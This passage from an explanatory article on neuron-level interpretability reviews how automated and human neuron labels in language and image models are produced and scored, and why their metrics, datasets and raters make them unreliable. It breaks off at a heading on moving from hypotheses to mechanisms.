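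In the extreme case, a neuron's column in a language model's matrix W₂ would contain only zeros. Such a neuron could detect weekdays perfectly and would still add nothing to the running total, whatever its activation. More realistically, the neuron adds something, but many other neurons carry the same information and the model's answer barely depends on this one. Barez and colleagues write that researchers catalogued a great deal of information in networks' activations between 2016 and 2019, and warn that researchers still need to consider what they can legitimately conclude from its presence.

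OpenAI had a test that took the output into account. It replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which amounts to

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

The change is the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement, averaged over many tokens. If the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, the score is 1. If they do no better than fixing the neuron at its average, the score is 0. But this test needs many extra runs of the model, and OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable stand-in. The ablation score also measures something slightly different from the correlation, namely whether an explanation captures the activations that matter to the output.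 It does not show whether the neuron does what its label suggests.

Huang and colleagues tested explanations of neurons by swapping activations between inputs. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is". A model that can count gives 2001 for the year 2000 and 2024 for the year 2023. Researchers run the prompt with 2000 and record the activation of a neuron labelled "years". Then they run it with 2023, but set that neuron to the recorded value. If the model relies on this neuron to represent the year in the prompt, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that affects the answer.

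The team ran swaps like this on tasks that GPT-2 XL could do without mistakes. These included converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital, and putting a verb in the past tense after "yesterday". Each task depended on a concept that appears in many of OpenAI's explanations, such as numbers, verbs or places. Together these concepts covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. For each task, the team made 256 pairs of prompts and counted how often a swap produced the answer that belonged to the other prompt.

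The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Because several neurons might produce the behaviour together, they also swapped groups, from 1% of the neurons up to all of them. They picked the groups at random, by how well OpenAI's explanations matched the concept, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts.

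Groups of neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random groups. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than random selection but much worse than measured activations. Someone who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit to change how GPT-2 XL handles verbs would have done about as well choosing neurons at random.

The explanations were a large part of the problem. When Huang and colleagues chose neurons by their activations instead, swapping the 20% of first-layer neurons that best followed the relevant words had about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The layer therefore did contain important neurons, and the explanations mostly failed to identify them. However, 20% of a layer is 1,280 neurons, and in the middle and later layers the team had to swap neurons in several consecutive layers to see an effect. They conclude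 that single neurons are probably not the best unit for explaining what causes a model's behaviour.

That conclusion does not hold for every model and task. In Llama, Arora and colleagues later changed the answers to more than half of their questions about state capitals by scaling one neuron. Their intervention could raise the neuron's activation to as much as twice its usual value, whereas a swap only gives it a value it takes on another prompt. They also found the neuron by estimating its contribution to the answers, not by searching for a suitable label. A single neuron can evidently have a clear effect on a narrow task, but a label based on the examples that activate it most is a poor way to find it.

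### Explanations based on the output

If a label built from inputs describes little of a neuron's effect, researchers can build labels from the effect itself. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

One of them, VocabProj, needs only the weights. When a neuron fires, it adds its column of W₂ to the running total, and at the end of the model a matrix called the unembedding turns the running total into a score for every token in the vocabulary. VocabProj skips everything in between and applies the unembedding directly to the neuron's column v:

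w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies just before it, and w contains one score per token. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. A language model reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description. The method ignores all the layers after the neuron, so it works worse for neurons in early layers, which have more layers after them.

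In TokenChange, the researchers instead run the model on 32 random pieces of text, hold the neuron at a high activation throughout, and record how the score of each possible next token changes on average. A language model then describes the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. Because the neuron is changed while the model runs, the results include whatever later layers do with its output.

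Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary ones in two tests. In the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers held the neuron at high activations while the model containing it continued prompts such as "I think". A language model judge then read the description and tried to pick out the resulting set of texts from among three. The model had produced the other two sets with random other units turned up. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

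The two tests covered 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, among other units. The labels from Choi and colleagues passed the input test for 89.8% of neurons, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. VocabProj and TokenChange, which build descriptions from a neuron's output, did better on the output test. Labels like "year format" were optimised to describe what activates a neuron, and their advantage there doesn't extend to describing the neuron's effect.

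Neither test is demanding. A meaningless description should pass the input test about half the time, since one group of sentences must have the higher average, and a description can pass even if the neuron does not respond to four of the five sentences meant to activate it. The 89.8% is therefore not comparable to the audit's precision of 0.64. On the output test, scores for neurons and features in the MLP blocks reached only 45% to 50%, not far above guessing, while those for features of the running total reached about 66%. A single neuron changes the running total only slightly, so its effect may be hard to recognise in a few lines of text.

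Output-based descriptions add most when they are combined with input-based ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business. Turning it up makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", and neither would suggest this alone. In most of their experiments, descriptions that drew on both inputs and outputs did best on both tests. For the Llama neurons, though, the labels from Choi and colleagues scored slightly higher on the input test.

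The team also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation. If neurons resemble these features, a label based only on inputs would miss something about the output more than half the time.

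Output descriptions have limits too. They can express only what the model's vocabulary can, so they are of little use for a neuron that tracks, say, a token's position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not separate the tokens a unit promotes from those it suppresses, so a description could mislead readers about the direction of the effect. They acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy.

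### Explanation systems since 2023

The 2023 audit tested GPT-4's explanations of a 2019 model, and both are long out of date. The most widely useful successor for language models is the set of labels that Choi and colleagues published in October 2024 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They compared the best of their 25 candidate explanations for each neuron with explanations written by a person.

Four people tried the task, and the one with the best scores, who was one of the study's authors, then spent six hours explaining 100 randomly chosen neurons. This expert saw the same top examples as the automatic system, could check an explanation's score and revise it, and tried about three explanations per neuron. On new excerpts, the automatic explanations scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automatic explanation scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

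Those scores came from a simulator that Choi and colleagues had trained on explanations from a system much like their own. Because the simulator might have learned patterns that no human reader would see, they repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary language model without that training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic explanations and 0.34 for the human ones. The explanations and neurons were the same, so a simulation score depends partly on the simulator.

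| Explanations | Network | Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| Choi and colleagues, automatic | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B, untrained for the task | 0.38 |
| Choi and colleagues, human expert | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B, untrained for the task | 0.34 |
| Choi and colleagues, automatic | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | trained for the task | 0.61 |
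| Choi and colleagues, human expert | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | trained for the task | 0.55 |

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported scores between 0.39 and 0.66, which are in the same range, although each of their explanations has to cover only one of a neuron's meanings.

Automatic explanations have clearly improved since 2023, though the table can't show by how much, because the networks, texts and simulators all differ. In OpenAI's results, most neurons scored close to zero. In Llama, the most common scores in each layer are around 0.5 or higher. The scores in some layers have two peaks, which suggests that one group of neurons is fairly easy to explain and another is not. OpenAI's scores declined steadily with depth, while Llama's fall until layer 11 and then rise again.

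On this measure, automatic explanations now do about as well as those written by a careful person who has a few minutes per neuron. Both leave a lot out, since even an average score of 0.61 corresponds to only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations, and 0.38 to about 14%. These scores come from test sets made up mostly of top examples, where an explanation written from top examples ought to do best.

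Choi and colleagues found that the best score among candidate explanations improves quickly over the first few and then levels off, so writing more won't help much. The curve was so regular that they could predict the results of 50 candidates from the first 25. Training the explainer on its own best explanations raised the level at which the curve flattens, but a second round added much less than the first.

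These scores also don't show whether the errors that Huang's team found have gone away. Choosing among 25 candidates by their simulation scores would not remove an error like the one about 2000 and 2001, since the five random excerpts in the test would rarely expose it. Choi and colleagues noticed a similar problem when people began to use their labels, as some neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated text. Users who wanted to steer the model needed to know when a neuron would be inactive as well as when it would be active. Choi and colleagues concluded that future scoring should measure precision.

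In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared systems that explain neurons in image networks. They paid online workers to say whether the thing an explanation describes appears in an image, then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations. The images covered the full range of activations, whereas earlier studies of this kind had shown people only the images that activate a neuron most.

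Linear explanations performed best overall, ahead of explanations from recent systems built on language models. This format, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. If an image has a 90% chance of showing a dog and a 5% chance of showing a cat, the predicted activation is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.8. Unlike a phrase such as "dogs and cats", the format can list several unrelated things and give each its own strength. Its success suggests that the short phrase has been one of the obstacles to good explanations, regardless of the writer's skill. However, the comparison mainly covered late layers of a few networks trained on ImageNet, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the study, so another format might be best for an early neuron such as 3b:379.

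Two systems for image networks add more checks when explaining a neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops the images that activate a neuron most to the part responsible, groups the crops, and proposes a separate concept for each group before verifying it. *LINE* (2026) has a language model propose concepts over several rounds, showing it how strongly the neuron responded to earlier proposals. Both should catch labels that merely sound plausible. But a strong response to a proposed concept shows only that the concept belongs in the explanation, and the neuron may also respond to things the system never proposed.

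Researchers still use the labels from 2024. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of how the model handles ethical questions, ranks neurons by how strongly they activate and relies on the labels to describe what those neurons respond to. It also uses a tool that shortens each label with a language model, groups neurons whose shortened labels are similar, and names each group with the same language model. The tool doesn't recheck the labels against the neurons' activations, so an error in a 2024 label can lead to a wrong name for a whole group in 2026.

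## Where the noise and uncertainty come from

A poor explanation doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron is hard to explain. To explain a neuron and score the explanation, researchers must choose which texts or images to run through the network, which activations to look at, which formula to use, and who or what judges which inputs fit. Any of these choices can change the result while the neuron stays the same. For example, the labels that Choi's team wrote for Llama scored much lower with a different simulator. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes the same problem for sparse autoencoder features, where a low score could be due to the feature, the explanation or the simulator.

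### One neuron in different datasets

The same neuron can have several convincing interpretations, depending only on which text researchers use to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran Google's language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start, which are often used to summarize the whole sentence. They call each of these numbers a neuron, although the numbers are entries in the running total, not neurons in an MLP block.

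For neuron 221, the top examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top examples from one Wikipedia collection began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top examples from novels, a character took something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these lists could easily have settled on a label for the neuron.

To check that they weren't imagining the patterns, the researchers mixed lists of top examples with lists of ten random sentences and judged them without knowing which was which. The two judges both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The researchers also tested random directions, which are combinations of all 768 numbers with weights chosen by chance, and both judges found a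 pattern in 82% of those lists. Directions that nobody had reason to think meaningful therefore produced convincing top examples about as often as neurons did.

Suppose, as an analogy, that a neuron measures only how far north a place is. The northernmost towns in Norway are Arctic fishing ports, those in Italy are in the Alps, and those in Australia are tropical. Each list has an obvious theme, but the neuron doesn't detect fishing, mountains or heat. The themes appear because each country covers a different range of latitudes and neighbouring towns tend to be alike.

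BERT's sentences seem to be arranged in much the same way. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source from its 768 numbers, so the sources cover different regions. Sentences with similar meanings are also close together, and those near the sentence that activates a neuron most tend to activate it strongly too. Sentences were more often close neighbours in lists where the annotators had seen a pattern than in lists where they had not.

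Unusual sentences also affected the top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was on the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the farthest 1%, or even 10%. The annotators were another source of error. One reported 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 lists.

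Some patterns did hold in all four sources. The team took 915 common tokens and, for each neuron, divided the sentences into five groups from low to high activation. They then checked whether each token became steadily more or less common from one group to the next, which should happen by chance in one case in 60. It happened in 23% to 30% of cases within a single source, and in 1.9% of cases in all four sources at once. That 1.9% is still far above what chance would produce across four sources, so BERT does have some directions with a general meaning. But most patterns found in one source did not hold in all four.

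These results may not apply fully to neurons in an MLP block, which are more natural units than entries in the running total. But they show that a tidy list of top examples proves little by itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, and the unexpected role of Llama's neuron 10,436 in adding numbers shows why.

### Medium and strong activations

Within a single dataset, the explanation of a neuron can depend on how strongly it is firing. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that neurons in OpenAI's CLIP network sometimes have a "distinct regime change between medium and strong activations", an observation they credit to Cammarata.

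For CLIP's Donald Trump neuron, the team collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Of the images more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the neuron less strongly. The most negative activations came from things like rainbow flags, the video game Fortnite, and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. Only four of the labelled images were about black or gay rights, so the team searched the web for 20 more without checking their activations first. These also reliably produced negative activations.

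A neuron's weaker activations can have their own function. According to Goh and colleagues, CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a separate neuron for each. The Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how the network represents Pence. "Donald Trump" therefore describes the neuron's strongest activations well, but someone who wanted to know how CLIP recognises Pence would have no reason to look at a neuron with that label.

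The curve detector 3b:379 is a milder case. Its weak activations come mostly from poorer versions of the same shape, although Cammarata could attribute only 55% of its output to curves. Nobody can tell from the top examples whether a neuron is more like 3b:379 or the Trump neuron. This also affects estimates of how many neurons people can understand. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic, and 6% not yet interpretable. They relied on feature visualizations and the images and words that activated each neuron most, so the share with one clear meaning across their whole activation range could well be lower.

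### How much of the influence the top examples carry

Weak activations would be less of a problem if they hardly affected the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set its neurons to zero one at a time and ran the network on the 50,000 images that ImageNet reserves for testing. For each image, they calculated

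impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

where "change" means the difference the neuron makes by being there, as a share of the network's total. The loss is a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the impacts, ignoring plus and minus signs.

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of impact: first layer | Share of impact: last block of layers | Share of impact: all neurons |
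|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

On average, each of a neuron's top 100 images accounts for seven or eight times as much of its impact as a typical image. But the other 49,900 images together account for 98.5% of the total. Some well-known methods explain a neuron from its top 15 or top 100 images, which account for about 0.3% and 1.5% of its impact.

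The experiment may exaggerate how widely the influence is spread. It ignores whether each shift is positive or negative, so thousands of tiny, accidental shifts add up instead of cancelling out. Also, setting a neuron to zero when it is usually somewhat active changes how the network processes even ordinary images. If Oikarinen and Weng had replaced each activation with the neuron's average, as other researchers often do, the influence might have been more concentrated.

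*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) suggests the opposite. It measured only the part of a neuron's effect that travels through later attention heads and from there directly to the output, and found that this effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images for each neuron. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different networks and different ways of counting effects. In a set of 50,000 images, 2% would still be up to 1,000 images, many more than most methods look at.

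The small share of a neuron's influence that comes from its top examples is often not representative of the rest. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 fires most strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dogs and similar animals, so descriptions based only on top examples mention the snow but not the dogs. Neuron 140 is easier to describe because it responds to birds at every activation strength, though the kind of bird varies.

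### Explanations as weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng address this problem with linear explanations, which describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For neuron 136, an explanation such as 5 × snow + 2 × dog would predict strong firing on a ski slope and moderate firing on a terrier.

To find the weights, the researchers first need the probability of each concept in each image, which they take from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image. They then search for weights that predict the neuron's real activations on all the images in a training set, not just the top examples. The search minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which leaves most concepts with a weight of zero. A second search builds the final explanation one concept at a time. At each step it tries ten promising candidates and keeps the one that helps most,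 and it stops at ten concepts or when another would add too little. The whole process takes about four seconds per neuron.

Linear explanations based on SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of neurons near the end of ResNet-50, measured on images not used in the search. The best of three older methods scored 0.19. The test images were not weighted towards top examples, so these scores are not comparable with those for Llama.

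Some of the improvement comes from using more words. When a later study, *Beyond Top Activations*, limited linear explanations to one concept each, they scored 0.24 in the same kind of test. About a quarter of the gain over the older method therefore comes from choosing a single concept by the whole range of activations rather than by the top examples, and the rest comes from the additional concepts.

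A correlation of 0.38 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng also calculated a version of OpenAI's ablation score, based on the network's error, which averaged only 0.07 out of 1. The older methods scored 0.02 at best. Oikarinen and Weng expect better explanations and simulators to raise these scores, but they believe that much of the difficulty comes from the neurons themselves.

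### What different scores reward

Even with perfect information about a neuron, the scoring formula affects which explanation ranks highest. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. It fires on the first three of the dataset's six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

"Dog" fits two images, and the neuron fires on both, so the label's precision is 2/2. The neuron fires on three images, and "dog" fits two of them, so the label's recall is 2/3. Two images are in both groups and three are in at least one, so the IoU is also 2/3. "Animal" fits all six images. The neuron fires on three of them, so the precision is 3/6. Every image on which it fires shows an animal, so the recall is 3/3. The IoU is 3/6.

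| Explanation | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, precision alone cannot distinguish the explanation "dog" from "pet", and recall alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". IoU is highest for "pet", the correct explanation. A very common test, in which people look at a neuron's top examples and say whether the explanation fits them, measures only recall, so it would give "animal" full marks.

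Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two mistakes into general tests. Each test starts with correct labels for which inputs contain a neuron's concept. In the missing-labels test, they delete each label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow, as "dog" is for the pets neuron. In the extra-labels test, they add labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. The altered labels should score lower than the originals, and a metric passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. This must hold both for real neurons from image and language models and for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

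Of the 18 metrics tested, five passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds.

Most of the other metrics fail because neurons often fire on few inputs and concepts often appear in few. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 images and an explanation fits exactly those 10. Its accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the explanation agree, is 100%. A much worse explanation that fits the same 10 images and 10 unrelated ones is still 99.9% accurate, because it agrees with the neuron on all the other images. Its intersection over union (IoU) is 0.5, compared with 1 for the first explanation. When a neuron fires on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall can detect the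 wrongly included images.

The way researchers choose the inputs can make a good metric unreliable. Correlation passed both tests when the inputs were a random sample. When half the inputs were top examples, as in the kind of test that can miss the error about 2000 and 2001, the correlation score dropped noticeably for only 60% of real neurons in the extra-labels test. A sample with many top examples makes correlation behave more like recall, so it tends to favour explanations that are too broad.

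Tests that generate their inputs with a model have the opposite bias. If someone asks a model for pictures of dogs and the neuron fires on all of them, "dog" looks like a perfect explanation even if the neuron would also fire on cats, because the test includes no cats. The 2023 audit of OpenAI's explanations avoided this by also using real text.

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement, and the five metrics are not equally good. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how reliably each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, using neurons whose correct concept they already knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81 each. Correlation with half top examples scored only 0.66. F1 and IoU probably did worse than plain correlation because they reduce each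 activation to "fires" or "doesn't fire", and no single threshold suits every neuron. A weakness of cosine similarity is that it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

### Noisy raters and rare concepts

Calculating a correlation requires someone to say whether the concept is present in each image. *Beyond Top Activations*, the study that paid online workers to rate explanations, estimates that this would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron over 50,000 images. The workers were also wrong about 23% of the time, an estimate based on having nine people rate each of 600 images for each of ten neurons and comparing their answers with ImageNet's labels.

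This makes the problem with Cammarata's labels for 3b:379 far worse for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a worker would make about 300 false marks for every correct one, and the correlation would be close to zero even for a perfect explanation. If three people labeled each image and their errors were independent, the majority would still be wrong about 13% of the time.

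The researchers reduced the cost and the noise with two statistical methods. The first, importance sampling, mostly selects images that should affect the correlation most, namely those for which both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept are far from average. The researchers corrected for the uneven selection by giving less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw counted a tenth as much. They also gave random selection a weight of 20% so that every image had some chance of being chosen. Importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

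The second method uses Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers. Suppose the researchers start by assuming that a concept has a 5% chance of being in any given image. If all three raters say yes, and each is wrong 23% of the time, the chance that the concept is there rises to about 66%. If two say yes and one says no, it is about 15%. A majority vote would treat both cases as a definite yes. The researchers can also start from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of a fixed 5%. Combining answers this way cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

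With both methods, the final study needed 180 images and three raters per image, and cost $2.16 for each explanation of each neuron. It covered five explanations of each neuron for 100 neurons in each of two networks, which cost $2,160 in total. The older approach would have cost about $90,000.

With this number of images and raters, the estimated correlation is off by 20% to 25% on average, so a true value of 0.20 would typically come out as about 0.15 or 0.25. Averages over 100 neurons are more reliable, but they depend on how the researchers combine the ratings. In the vision transformer, the same ratings gave linear explanations an average score of 0.10 when the starting assumption was the same for every image, and 0.25 when it came from SigLIP.

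Linear explanations came first both times with only one concept each, which suggests that choosing a concept by the whole range of activations helps. However, the method uses SigLIP to choose the concept, so when SigLIP also supplies the starting assumption, it helps both to write the explanation and to grade it. The method also minimises squared error, which is close to maximising correlation. The University of California San Diego group that ran the study had invented linear explanations, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

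No method did well, and even the best averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. Human raters may not be essential for such comparisons, since an evaluation that used SigLIP alone had an error only about 15% higher than the study with people. In an earlier version, Oikarinen and colleagues found that researchers without a model like SigLIP can still save a good deal by choosing images according to the neuron's activation alone.

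### Learning in reverse

Even when raters make no errors, a sample of images can favour the wrong concept by chance. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large this effect can be. They first observe that naming a neuron's concept is roughly machine learning in reverse. Engineers training a network to recognise cats know the concept and search for weights whose output matches it, while researchers naming a neuron know the weights and search a list of concepts for one that matches the output.

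Both searches pick whatever does best on a limited sample, and the winner may do worse on new data. Statisticians have long had ways to limit this risk for machine learning, and Yan and colleagues apply them to neurons. Suppose the list has m concepts, the sample has n images, and the score is accuracy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every concept on the list differs from its true value by no more than

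√( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a 5% risk of failure, the limit on the error in each concept's measured accuracy is 0.023. The winner could be overrated by that much and the truly best concept underrated by the same amount, so the winner's true accuracy is within 0.046 of the best available. The limit depends on the logarithm of the number of concepts, so testing 20,000 concepts would raise it only to 0.026. Using four times as many images would halve the limit.

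The guarantee is tightest for accuracy, which is one of the metrics that fail both the missing-labels and the extra-labels test. For a rare concept, being within 0.046 of the best accuracy means almost nothing, since even a very bad explanation can be 99.9% accurate. For IoU, only images in which the neuron fires or the concept appears count towards n. If 500 of the 10,000 images do, the limit is about 0.10, and the winner could fall short of the best concept by about 0.21, which would be enough to confuse "dog" with "pet" in many cases.

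In one example, Yan and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, a method for naming neurons, on a neuron in ResNet-50. The resulting name was "merchandising" with a sample of 100 images, "slogan" with 1,000, and "signage" with 10,000 or 50,000.

The guarantee assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are independent random draws from the population of interest. It also assumes that the labels showing which concepts appear in each image are correct, so it does not cover errors by raters. Because it only compares the chosen concept with the others on the list, it can hold even when the explanation is nearly useless, such as when the best concept has an IoU of 0.1.

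Choosing which population to sample is a separate problem. A large random sample of Quora questions would support a guarantee only about Quora questions, and BERT's neuron 221 would still appear to detect questions about songs. More data from the same population reduces the noise but does not remove this kind of illusion.

### Whether the same label comes back

Yan and colleagues also measure stability, meaning how often a method gives the same answer when the images change a little. Using the bootstrap, they randomly draw a new set of the same size from the original images, putting each image back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They name the neuron using the new set, repeat the process 100 times, and count how often each concept is chosen.

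Researchers compared CLIP-Dissect with an older method, Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect uses a model like CLIP to judge which words fit an image, while Network Dissection compares the parts of an image where a neuron fires with the objects people have outlined in it.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs won by the most frequent concept | Network Dissection: share of runs won by the most frequent concept | CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | Network Dissection: concepts needed to cover 90% of runs |
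|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 79% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 91% | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 28% | 5.6 | 7.0 |

A published label may therefore be one of several that the same method would have produced from slightly different images. Neither method is more stable in every network. Some of the variation is probably harmless, because a switch from "slogan" to "signage" counts as a complete change of answer. Stability is also weak evidence of quality, since a method that labeled every neuron "animal" would be perfectly stable.

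Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of concepts instead of a single label. They add the most frequent concepts one by one until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the right concept were not in the set, at least 95 runs would have missed it, which is very unlikely as long as each run has a good chance of finding it. From this they derive a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept.

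This guarantee requires that the right concept be on the list and that its true score beat every other concept's by a clear margin. If a polysemantic neuron responds about equally to cats and cars, neither concept has that margin. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original images and so share any peculiarities of those images.

Yan and colleagues motivate their work with an example of this danger. A network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and its decision seems to depend on a neuron that responds to markings one hospital puts on its images but appears to detect cloudy areas in the lungs. If that hospital's patients often have cloudy lungs, the neuron could get the same wrong label from each of 100 new samples of the same X-rays, while a few X-rays from another hospital might expose the mistake.

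## When a neuron-level explanation is good enough

A hospital using the pneumonia network would need to know that the neuron's label was right before relying on a diagnosis, but a researcher choosing what to study next could start from the same label and lose perhaps a week if it was wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the best explanation of a network depends on what the explanation is for, such as making crude changes to the network's behaviour, guaranteeing its performance or satisfying scientific curiosity. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Precision here means fineness of detail, and they add that people must also choose how to measure it.

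Some of the disagreement about whether anyone understands a neuron therefore comes from people using different standards for understanding. Four common uses of neuron-level explanations require different evidence.

| Use | Errors that matter most | Tests that find them |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | The label has no real connection to the neuron | New inputs from several datasets, with random neurons for comparison |
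| Describing part of a mechanism | The network ignores the neuron's information or uses it for something else | Interventions whose results the researchers predicted |
| Detecting a concept | False alarms and missed cases | A random sample of the inputs that the detector will meet |
| Editing the network or supporting a safety claim | Side effects, backup components and other causes of the behaviour | Interventions that also measure unrelated abilities, plus tests of the whole network |

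### The same neuron as a hypothesis and as a detector

In a hypothetical example, a neuron is labeled "requests for medical advice", and a dataset of 10,000 texts contains 100 such requests. The neuron fires on 64 of them and on 198 other texts, for a total of 262.

The explanation's precision is 64 out of 100, or 0.64, the same as the average in the 2023 audit of OpenAI's explanations. Its recall is 64 out of 262, or 0.24. Its IoU is 64 out of the 298 texts in at least one group, or 0.21.

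The label is a promising hypothesis because the neuron fires on 64% of the requests but only 2% of the other texts, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It also suggests a useful next step, which is to read the 198 other texts on which the neuron fires. If most of them are about illness, "health" may be a better label. If they are about football, the neuron is probably polysemantic.

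Now suppose a company uses the neuron to flag requests for medical advice. It catches 64 of the 100 requests, but only 64 of its 262 alarms are correct. For a detector, precision is the share of alarms that are correct (0.24 here), and recall is the share of real cases it catches (0.64). These two values are swapped in the test of the explanation, where precision is the share of texts fitting the phrase that make the neuron fire. Someone who read that the label had a precision of 0.64 might therefore expect about two-thirds of the alarms to be correct, when about three-quarters are false. IoU is 0.21 either way because it treats the texts that fit the phrase and the texts that make the neuron fire alike.

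The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the concept is. If only 10 of 10,000 texts were requests for medical advice and the neuron fired at the same rates, it would produce about 6 correct alarms and 200 false ones. In a test set with 100 requests and 100 other texts, it would produce 64 correct alarms and 2 false ones, and would look excellent. A detector therefore needs to be tested on the same mix of texts it will be used on.

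Even this poor detector could be useful for some purposes. Someone who wanted examples of medical questions could find 64 by reading 262 texts instead of 10,000. But if each missed request could harm someone, 36 misses in 100 would be too many, even if there were few false alarms.

### From a hypothesis to a mechanism

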